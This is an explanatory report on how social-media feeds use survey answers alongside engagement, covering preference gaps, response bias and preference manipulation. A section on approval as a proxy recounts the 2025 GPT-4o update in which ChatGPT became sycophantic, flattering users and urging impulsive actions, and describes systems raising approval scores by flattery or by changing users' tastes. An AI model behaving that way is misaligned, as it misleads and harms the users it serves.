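Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, looked for a similar gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts in a mock feed and were told to react instinctively. They then saw eight different posts of the same types, from fact-checks to conspiracy theories, and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but had not engaged more with high-quality sources in the mock feed.

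Of the 38 people who took this test and used social media for news, 34 showed a gap, which the researchers defined as engaging with a type of low-quality post and then giving that type one coin or none. This definition was easy to meet. Someone with no strong views who spread the ten coins evenly over the eight posts would give most of them one coin each, so a single reaction to a low-quality post could count as a gap. The researchers left out the four people without a gap because they wanted to interview those who had one. Their 20 interviews can show how people explain the gap, but not how common it is.

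In the interviews, participants chose from 15 posts to build a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their feeds were also about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked one, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers.

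The Twitter audit deserves more weight on that point than Kim's study. Kim's participants were choosing for someone else, and people may well recommend variety to a stranger but avoid it themselves. The participants also chose from a collection that the researchers had deliberately balanced, and six of the 20 were political independents.

People engage with things they don't want partly on impulse, and partly because it takes time to find out that something is no good. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "tolerance" for when someone opens a post out of curiosity, realises they don't want it and carries on anyway. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, users described this as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. Most recommenders record it as a click, and so count it as a success. When the researchers changed how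 a large video platform's system labelled such behaviour, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. Platforms can evidently close some of the gap between what people engage with and what they want by interpreting behaviour more carefully, without surveying users.

### Few answers, from unusual people

A feed can give survey answers only limited weight because there are so few of them. If someone watches 200 videos a day and answers one question a week, the platform has 1,400 viewing times for every answer. Asking more often would help only up to a point, because people tire of questions and answer carelessly. The Twitter audit included attention checks for this reason, but it still could not rule out fatigue after asking about twenty tweets.

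The people who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Enthusiasts are more willing to respond, so a survey of how many users approve of their feed can overstate approval.

| | Users | Share who answer | Answers | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 40% |

In these invented figures, 48% of all users approve of the feed, but 69% of the answers are favourable. Surveying ten million people the same way would still give 69%, because more data reduces noise but not bias. The platform can correct for the bias statistically if it knows which users are the enthusiasts. To account for people who disliked the feed so much that they deleted the app, it would have to find a way to reach them.

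### Flattering answers, and the wording of the question

People also adjust their answers to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Kim and colleagues had participants choose for an invented person instead of judging their own habits, partly to avoid this bias. But people asked to design an ideal feed for someone else may also give high-minded answers.

It is hard to say how large this bias is. The Twitter audit is somewhat reassuring, because selecting tweets by participants' answers did little to remove attacks on the other political side. People who were answering mainly to appear virtuous would probably have rejected those tweets. But TikTok feeds contain plenty of trash as well as partisan content, and people may be more embarrassed to admit that they want the trash.

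Users' answers also depend on what a question asks and how it is worded. A viewer might reasonably answer yes to "Did you enjoy this video?" but no to "Was it worth your time?" and "Do you want more like it?" In the audit, the algorithm's choices scored better than the chronological tweets on how happy they made readers, but worse on how calm they left them. Zou and colleagues asked people about concrete situations, such as playing a video at high speed, rather than whether they had experienced "tolerance", a word that would have meant little to them.

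Questioning people at greater length may produce better answers. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested an interview that helped people describe the feed they wanted. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in feeds built from the interviews and disapproved of 22%, compared with 50% and 28% for a baseline. The interview had no detectable effect on how people rated the baseline posts, so it does not appear to have made them more generous raters overall. The six-point gain is real but modest, and few people will sit through an interview before watching short videos.

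Users' answers also depend on when they are asked. Someone who has just laughed at a clip will rate it more highly than they would the next morning, when they have forgotten the clip and remember going to bed late. Platforms have a practical reason to ask right away, because ranking requires information about individual videos and immediate answers measure those better. But later answers are a better measure of the evening as a whole, and people may judge their own habits more soundly by then.

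### Wanting different things at different times

An honest person can give two different but true answers about what they want, partly because their impulses can conflict with their reflective judgment. Philosophers and some researchers use the term "considered preferences" for what people would choose under better conditions, which *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) lists as adequate information, more options and enough self-control. A quick survey answer is only a rough guide to these preferences, because someone who ticks "more like this" on a phone at midnight may not have thought about the choice.

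What people want can also vary without any inner conflict. A person may want recipes at six o'clock, comedy at nine and nothing at midnight, and endorse all three. *Tasteply* (2026) describes a prototype feed that separates lasting tastes from those tied to a situation, and lets users move between the situational ones on a map. One participant in its small interview study proposed that a like should update only the tastes active at the time, so liking a recipe at six would not affect what the feed shows at nine. This seems sensible, but the platform would need to know the user's situation, and users would have to specify it each time or let the platform guess.

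### Users who steer the algorithm

Many users think about how the platform will use their answers and viewing data. Suppose someone would get 2 points of enjoyment from a cat video, but believes that watching it will fill their next 20 slots with cat videos worth 0.8 points each instead of a varied mix worth 1 point each. They would gain 2 points now and lose 4 later, so they swipe away, and the platform wrongly records that they dislike cat videos.

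Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 750 people to listen to two five-minute sessions on a purpose-built music player, and analysed data from 657 of them. The player always chose songs at random, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what participants believed. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest read nothing about how it worked.

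Participants who believed the algorithm was counting likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed it was counting listening time. People who received neither message fell in between. Average listening time per song did not change detectably, and there was only weak evidence that those who believed listening time counted had started to vary it more, staying longer on some songs and leaving others sooner.

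A second part of the experiment suggests that participants did not press the buttons only because the instructions had drawn attention to them. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed they were helping to study the public's taste in music. Neither half received extra encouragement to press buttons as part of this comparison. Those expecting recommendations apparently wanted to teach the algorithm something, since they rated more songs than the others. Cen and colleagues report in another draft of the paper that the difference was about 2.7 songs among people under 35 and 4.4 among older people.

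Nearly half of the participants also said they do this on real platforms. Some ignore things they like for fear of seeing too many of them. Others browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods.

A user who likes a video to get more like it comes close to stating a preference, and has thought at least briefly about their future feed. But what a like means depends on what the user believes about the algorithm. If TikTok announced that likes mattered much more, people would start using them differently, and a model trained on the old likes would infer preferences less accurately from the new ones. Survey answers have the same problem once users notice that answering changes what they see.

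### When the feed changes what people want

Better questions might overcome each of these problems by uncovering a preference the user already has. A deeper difficulty is that the feed helps to form users' preferences. People discover their tastes partly by trying things, so someone whose feed has never contained pottery may not know to ask for it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) examines what happens when a company controls what people try. People learn what they like from varied experience, but they learn much less from things that always come together, because they can't tell which part they enjoyed.

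A feed can also change tastes that people already have. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If he did see them, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Bob rates each showing at −100 before the change and +100 after it. If a period without conspiracy theories counts as 0, three periods with them look like this:

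| Period | Bob's rating at the time | What the original Bob would have said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | +100 | −100 |
| 3 | +100 | −100 |
| Total | +100 | −300 |

After n periods, Bob's own ratings add up to −100 + 100(n − 1), which is above zero whenever n is greater than 2. A system that maximises his satisfaction over three or more periods will therefore convert him. If surveyed in the third period, Bob would honestly say he was happy. His rising satisfaction score would not show whether the feed had got better at serving him or had changed him into someone easier to satisfy.

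Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose a system can permanently change a person's tastes and then achieve a higher average satisfaction per period than was possible before. If it plans far enough ahead, its best policy will be to make the change, however unpleasant the change is at first. Planning less far ahead removes that incentive but creates other harmful ones. Clickbait, for example, pleases people now but loses their trust later, and only a system that looks ahead will take that loss into account.

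*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in an earlier simulation, using artificial users whose tastes drifted towards whatever their feed could easily satisfy. One recommender maximised the user's next reaction, and another maximised engagement over the whole series of choices. A third also considered long-term engagement, but was penalised for choices that would not have suited users' original tastes, or the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The researchers scored each recommender's choices in three ways.

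| Recommender | Judged by tastes at the time | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reaction | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender does best when judged by users' tastes after it has changed them, but is worse than useless when judged by their original tastes. The third recommender does well in the last two columns because the researchers trained it to. Its engagement is about 30% lower, at 5.28 rather than 7.49. The paper calls this loss slight, but few companies that sell advertising would accept it. The researchers also set up the simulation so that a recommender would gain by changing people's tastes, and they warn that this won't hold everywhere.

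Experiments on real people have had mixed results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had nearly 5,000 participants, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching them the other way had no comparable effect, probably in part because they kept following activist accounts they had found through the algorithm. The experiment had no significant effect on which party users identified with.

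*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) provides evidence against this from four experiments with YouTube videos. Changing the recommendations altered what people watched and for how long, but barely affected their political attitudes. Participants in the main experiments watched only five videos, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of months of use. Both studies were about politics, whereas most of what a TikTok feed could change is people's taste in entertainment. Those tastes might be easier to influence than political attitudes, but changing them would usually matter less.

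In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules for deciding whose judgement should count if a feed changes people. They found a serious flaw in each, as five of the rules illustrate.

| Judge the feed by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's tastes at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| The user's tastes at the end | It pays even more, because his early objections no longer count |
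| The user's tastes at the start | If he arrives as a conspiracy theorist, the feed keeps him one |
| The tastes he would have had without the feed | The feed gets no credit for helping him to improve on them |
| Every version of the user, all of whom must be at least as well off | Often the only permitted feed is none |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone can't settle which changes in what people want are legitimate. The same numbers could describe Bob or someone who dislikes opera, hears a lot of it and comes to love it. Bob's first self may seem the real one, but most people would side with the opera lover's later self. The researchers remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

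### Approval is a proxy too

A feed that ranked videos by survey answers would maximise approval, which is only a proxy for what is good for people. The clearest example of how this can go wrong comes from ChatGPT. Its users can rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the kind of deliberate feedback that critics of watch time want feeds to use.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, much as a feed ranks videos by a value formula. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company's early assessment was that this and other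 changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The usual tests missed it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results from users. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

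OpenAI did not measure how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the case shows that rewarding approval can contribute to such a failure, but not that it was the only cause. The mechanism is plausible, and Carroll and colleagues had described it a year earlier. A system that is rewarded when people look back and approve can raise its score by doing better work or by flattering the people who judge it, and flattery is often easier.

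Something similar could happen to a feed trained on survey answers. Videos that tell viewers they were right all along, or make them feel informed without informing them, might do very well on "Was this worth your time?", and creators would soon learn to make more of them. Goodhart's law applies to survey answers as well as to watch time, which is a reason to use the two together. Combining them could help identify padded videos that hold attention but get poor ratings, and worthy lectures that get good ratings from people who don't finish them. But it may not filter out flattering nonsense, which can score well on both measures.

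### Is it paternalistic to favour people's better judgement?

If a feed gives more weight to what people say they want than to what they do, somebody has to decide that their stated wishes count for more. Critics may call this paternalism and argue that a company in Beijing or California should not overrule a user who plainly wants to watch another prank video.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes unjustified paternalism as trying to help someone but acting on your own idea of their interests instead of theirs. Its example is a monitoring system that protects somebody's safety when they would have preferred privacy. A platform is paternalistic in this sense if it fills a feed with lectures because its staff think lectures are good for people, but not if it shows fewer prank videos to someone who has asked for fewer.

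A company that ranks a feed also has to choose which of its users' wishes to respect when those wishes conflict. Even ranking by watch time, which looks neutral, favours users' impulses over what they want on reflection. A user who complains about outrage but keeps reading it gets more outrage.

This reply works well for users who have said what they want. Most have said very little, so a platform has to predict their answers from those of other users, and the objection partly applies again. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a paper about persuasion by AI systems, warns that a system built around a poor model of someone's reflective preferences could undermine the autonomy it was supposed to protect. For example, someone who loves prank videos might stop being shown them because other people of the same age said they regretted watching them. Behaviour can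 act as a safeguard. If the user searches for pranks and says they enjoy them, the prediction was wrong and the platform should drop it.

The reply also covers only the user's own good. A feed based on the Twitter participants' answers would have removed many tweets from the other political side. A platform might be right to restore those tweets to reduce polarisation, but it would be overriding its users' answers for the sake of society. It would have to defend the decision on those grounds, and could not claim to be giving people what they want.

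Stated preferences are hardest to follow when a person's own requests conflict. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that and order her a burger. A TikTok user who sets a midnight limit at lunchtime and dismisses it at midnight creates the same conflict. Enforcing the earlier request means overriding what the person wants now, but dropping it defeats its purpose.

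Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest learning people's preferences about their own preferences. Alice could say in advance whether her later self may cancel the rule, perhaps only after a ten-minute wait. This would also help with changing tastes. Ashton and Franklin point out that people often consent to having their tastes changed, so a feed that blocked every change would fail them too. Someone might welcome a feed that teaches them to like jazz and object to one that teaches them to like gambling. But the platform would still have to ask, few people would answer, and their feeds might already have shaped their views.

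## How platforms train feeds on survey answers

Users answer surveys about videos they have already watched. To improve the feed, the platform has to use those answers to predict what the same users, and millions of others, would say about videos they haven't been asked about. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual posts in this way.

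### From a few answers to every ranking

The platform first shows a question with a small random share of views. Kuaishou, a Chinese rival of Douyin, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, and users can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that users respond to less than 2% of the questions. A billion views therefore produce fewer than 100,000 answers.

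Kuaishou surveys people about a video only after they have watched seven seconds or half of it, so that they have seen enough to judge. But this means it gets no answers about videos people swipe away from at once.

Next, the platform corrects for who answers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reported that users of a large Google recommender answered about 2% of surveys, and answered more often when they were satisfied. The team trained a model to estimate how likely each user was to answer a survey about each item, then weighted each answer by one divided by that probability.

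The invented survey in the previous section shows how this works. Enthusiasts had a 10% chance of answering, so each of their answers gets a weight of 10. Other users had a 1% chance, so each of their answers gets a weight of 100. The 1,600 approving enthusiasts now count as 16,000 people, and the 320 other approving users count as 32,000. Together they make up 48,000 of the 100,000 users, or 48%, which is the true approval rate. The unweighted answers gave 69%.

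Without a cap, an answer from someone with a 0.1% chance of responding would count a thousand times, so Christakopoulou and colleagues limited the weights and accepted that some bias would remain. In a live test, their correction reduced unsatisfying experiences, especially in groups with low response rates. But weighting can only correct for differences that the platform can detect. If two users look identical in its records and only the satisfied one answers, weighting can't account for the other's dissatisfaction.

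The platform then trains a model to predict the answers. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, this model is small and takes as inputs the predictions that the main system already makes, such as the chances of a like, a skip or a long watch. The main system learned to make those predictions from billions of recorded views, so the small model mainly has to learn which combinations of predicted behaviour go with a good answer. It might learn that a long expected watch is a good sign when a like is also probable, but a bad one when the user is also likely to press "Not interested". This is much easier than learning about users and videos from nothing, and a few thousand answers a day can be enough.

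In effect, the survey answers help to set the weights that staff would otherwise choose by hand. But the method can't distinguish between two videos if all its inputs are the same for both, even if users would be glad to have watched one and regret watching the other. The predictions are also weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in the answers. Predictions this weak can still improve a feed on average across billions of rankings, but they are a poor guide to what one person will think of one video.

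Finally, the platform adds the predicted answer to the value formula, either as another weighted term or as a boost or penalty.

Kuaishou does the last two steps differently. Li and colleagues put the survey answers inside the main ranking model, but give them their own small set of adjustable numbers, which behavioural data cannot overwrite. A further step, adapted from a method for training chatbots, trains the main model to rank videos that users called satisfying above ones they called dissatisfying. The team tested this for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the app.

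| Measure | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Li and colleagues interpret the extra time as sustained value to users, but a week of data can't establish that. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that sessions also grow when videos become harder to stop watching. The better survey answers make that explanation less likely, but people gave them during a video rather than after a session.

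### What TikTok and YouTube have disclosed

TikTok's leaked formula of 2021 had no term for survey answers, but a later paper by TikTok engineers, *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), includes one. *USM* describes two surveys that TikTok shows in the For You feed. One asks whether users liked the videos they recently viewed, with the options "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. Users can choose reasons such as sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, spammy or uninteresting.

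A model predicts how likely the user is to choose each of these answers, and TikTok adds the predictions to the score:

final score = sum of (weight × predicted survey answer) + scores for likes, follows and other actions

In the first section's example, the video of the street argument scored 32.4 and the bicycle repair video scored 22.4. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that the viewer would answer "I don't like it" about the argument and a 5% chance for the repair, and TikTok sets the weight on that answer at −50. The argument's score falls by 15 to 17.4 and the repair's falls by 2.5 to 19.9, so the repair video now plays first. These weights are invented, because TikTok has not published the real ones.

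After the launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. Yu and colleagues also claim a significant gain in daily active users.

The system does more to avoid bad videos than to find good ones. Yu and colleagues train the model on the satisfaction survey by separating "I don't like it" from every other answer, so a video that left someone indifferent counts the same as one they loved. A feed could therefore do well by this measure even if viewers were indifferent to every video in it.

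The engineers also found three of the most informative inputs were the user's language, region and device. This makes sense for predicting what people find offensive, since norms differ between countries. But someone whose tastes are unusual for their region may miss videos they would have enjoyed, because of how others there answered TikTok's surveys.

YouTube has used surveys for longer. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube's Cristos Goodrow explained that the company measures "valued watchtime", which counts the time spent on a video only if the viewer rates it four or five stars. If someone watches three ten-minute videos and gives them five, three and two stars, YouTube counts 30 minutes of watch time but 10 minutes of valued watchtime. A model predicts ratings for viewers who don't answer, and YouTube checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. Goodrow gave a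 reason for the change close to the one critics give, which was that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

Valued watch time is useful only if the ratings distinguish between videos. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said it was hard to get people to choose anything below a four on a five-point scale. If almost every video gets four or five stars, valued watch time is nearly the same as watch time. Platforms have tried to solve this by offering more demanding options. One YouTube survey from 2018 had a single negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that ran from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". In an early report, Arab News likewise described the system's aim as promoting videos that people would rank among the best they had recently watched.

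YouTube now tells creators that it judges videos by appeal (whether people choose to watch), engagement (whether they stay) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). It doesn't say how much each counts. It also overrules satisfaction in some cases. Goodrow writes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube doesn't want to recommend such videos. For news and information, the company relies on human evaluators who rate how trustworthy videos and channels are, and on models that extend those ratings to the rest of the site. YouTube therefore applies the broadest of the three standards of benefit in the first section, under which a feed can be bad for people who approve of it.

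### Meta's model of true interests

In January 2026 Meta described the User True Interest Survey model, a system trained on survey answers for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Every day, Meta asks users in a random sample of viewing sessions one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, converts them to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict them from the main system's predictions and additional information about the user and the video.

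Meta uses the predictions at two stages. In the final ranking, it modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. Earlier in the process, the predictions help choose which videos will be ranked. This matters because a ranking formula can only reorder the videos it receives, so it can't add pottery videos to the feed if none were shortlisted, however much weight it gives them.

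Before this, Meta identified interests with rules of thumb based on behaviour. It checked both those rules and the new model against survey answers. Precision, the share of videos identified as matching a user's interests that the user said were a match, was 48.3% for the rules and 63.2% for the model. Recall, the share of truly matching videos that a method finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

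Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the user's interests. For every 1,000 videos, the results would look like this:

| | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos identified as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Of those, the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Matching videos missed | 215 | 133 |

The improvement is large, but the old rules performed poorly. Guessing that no video matched would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. When the new model predicts a match, it is still wrong more than a third of the time.

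Meta then ran a live test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Users also saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

The gain in ratings shows that the predictions work in practice. It is weaker evidence of a benefit to users, because the company trained the feed on much the same kind of answer that it then used to judge it. The rise in engagement is surprisingly big, about ten times the gain in watch time at Kuaishou. In its announcement, Meta did not define "total user engagement" or say how long the test lasted.

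A video can also match someone's interests without benefiting them. For example, a man trying to give up gambling could truthfully rate a betting video five out of five for matching his interests.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Another team at Meta tried a different question, whose answer was meant to predict whether a user would return. In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for a 2026 conference on social media, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five options from "very likely" to "very unlikely". For comparison, they asked other users either whether the video matched their interests or "Was this video worth your time?"

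The surveys ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, on a video feed that Bakhshi and colleagues do not name. The question appeared right after a randomly chosen video, whether the user had watched or skipped it. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for non-response, using users' age, region, activity and time on the platform.

They then built a model that predicted whether each user would return the next day. Its inputs already included 28 days of engagement, activity on the same day, the user's reactions to the video and details of its content. The researchers added one survey answer per user and checked how much the predictions improved, both for all users and for "low-signal" users, who had little history on the platform.

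| Survey answer added | Number of answers | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Matches your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |
| Worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |

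AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person who returned than to a random person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The question about returning improved every figure. Neither of the other questions made a statistically significant difference.

An improvement of five percentage points from a single tap is impressive. Among low-signal users, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 points, more than any like, share or comment did. But the answer may depend as much on the person as on the video. Someone who opens the app every evening will tend to answer "likely" after almost any video, while someone about to delete the app will answer "unlikely" even after a video they enjoyed. Both answers would help predict who comes back, but they wouldn't show that the video influenced that decision.

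To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate *p*, the probability that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. They left out neutral answers, which made the model worse. The estimate changes the ranking score as follows:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if *p* is above 0.76, and otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − *p*) if *p* is below 0.38, and otherwise 0

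The platform tunes α and β, with β between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't give their values. The table shows three example videos, using invented base scores, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5.

| Predicted probability | Adjustment | Base score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +α = +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 0.50 | none | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.30 | −0.08β = −0.04 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

The adjustments reverse the order of the three videos. If the video now in last place had started with a base score of 1.20, though, it would have stayed at the top with 1.16. Adjustments this small from the survey model change the order only when videos have close base scores; otherwise, engagement determines the ranking.

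A video with a predicted score of 0.77 gets the same boost as one with 0.99, while the demotion grows as the score falls. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold where 80% of the model's positive predictions were right, and the lower one where 60% of its negative predictions were right. About two in five demotions will therefore affect a video that the user would have come back for. This is a reason to keep the penalty small, especially for creators whose videos score just below the lower threshold.

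The team tested the new ranking for 14 days.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper's text gives these changes in percentage points, but its table gives them as percentages, which makes more sense for a count such as sessions per user. The effect on return visits is tiny. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about one extra time in eleven months. In percentage terms, reports fell about 45 times as much as sessions rose. The model was built to bring people back, but its clearest effect was that they saw things they objected to less often, which probably benefits them more than extra visits would.

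### What happens if retention picks the questions

The three questions were not equally useful for predicting whether people would return the next day. Meta asked more than 76,000 people whether a video had been worth their time, and their answers did not help predict this. A company that chose its survey questions by how well they predict return visits would keep the question about returning and drop the one about whether the video was worth people's time.

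Platforms choose survey questions by what the answers correlate with. Workshop participants reported trying different wordings until the answers correlated with measures they already used. According to former Facebook employees, the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Yu and colleagues say the share of "like" answers to TikTok's satisfaction survey correlates strongly with daily active users, and they recommend the survey partly for that reason.

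Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the terms in a ranking formula from the results a platform uses to decide whether to launch a new formula. Those results typically come from tests of one or two weeks. A platform can give survey answers substantial weight in the formula, then remove that weight if people visit less. Under such a rule, survey answers shape the feed only where using them doesn't reduce visits.

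People can intend to return without being glad they watched. The survey question asks them to predict their behaviour, and they can predict habits they dislike. A student who watches celebrity gossip every night, and wishes they didn't, should truthfully answer "very likely". In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the student's reflective self is predicting what both selves will do, and the platform is recording that prediction as approval.

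Bakhshi and colleagues' data suggest that intending to return for more content and finding it worthwhile overlap but are not the same. They averaged each user's answers within each type of content and compared the averages across questions. Intention to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time", so the two share about 40% of their variation. The correlation averaged 0.69 for content such as learning, motivation and DIY. For celebrities, technology and fashion it averaged 0.51, and intention to return was more strongly correlated with whether the video matched the user's interests, at 0.65. So people who say they will come back for a lesson usually also think it was worth their time. That inference is less reliable for celebrity videos, and a large share of a short-video feed is closer to celebrity news than to lessons.

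Asking users whether a video was "worth your time" could still be useful, but people may say yes too easily. Workshop participants called the question a low bar that in practice failed to separate videos that were somewhat worth people's time from those that were very much worth it. Answers that hardly vary are of little use for prediction. A stricter question, such as whether the user would choose to watch the video again, might work better.

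The "worth your time" question has also had a benefit that next-day return doesn't measure. When Facebook added predicted answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Ranking by a survey question can raise retention even if the answers don't predict whether users return. Answers to "matches your interests" did not significantly improve Bakhshi and colleagues' predictions of return, yet Meta reports that ranking by a very similar question on Reels raised retention in every use it tried. One answer about one video is weak evidence of whether a particular person will open the app tomorrow, but choosing thousands of videos better for that person may change whether they do. Testing whether answers predict return is therefore a poor way to choose between questions, even for a company that cares only about retention.

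### How good an objective is retention?

Some people outside the industry also defend the use of retention. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) classes long-term retention, survey answers and user controls as "clear" signals of what users want, and watch time, likes and comments as ambiguous. This makes sense because opening an app is more of a decision than letting the next video play. For the same reason, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

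The evidence for "long-term" value is limited, however. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only next-day return, that their live test lasted 14 days, and that neither establishes longer-run value to users. A feed that people regret after six months could pass both tests. They also note that their survey question covers one recommendation and misses the session around it.

Short tests can even be misleading about whether a change will raise or lower watch time. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. By three months it had recovered and was higher than among users without the change. A company that decided after two weeks would probably have rejected the change.

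Whether users return is also hard to optimise directly, because so many things affect it. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) compared six recommenders on the film website MovieLens, with 1,508 people who took part for at least a month. The recommender that aimed to get users to return did not significantly change whether they did, and users tended to have a worse opinion of it than of the baseline. MovieLens, with a few thousand active users, has far less data than TikTok, so this is weak evidence about what a large platform could do.

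The same experiment had more encouraging results for combining signals. A recommender trained on what users did got more activity than one trained on their ratings, but also more low ratings and "not interested" clicks, and users had to browse more to find something. Another recommender, which learned from both kinds of feedback as it went along, kept the extra activity without the extra browsing.

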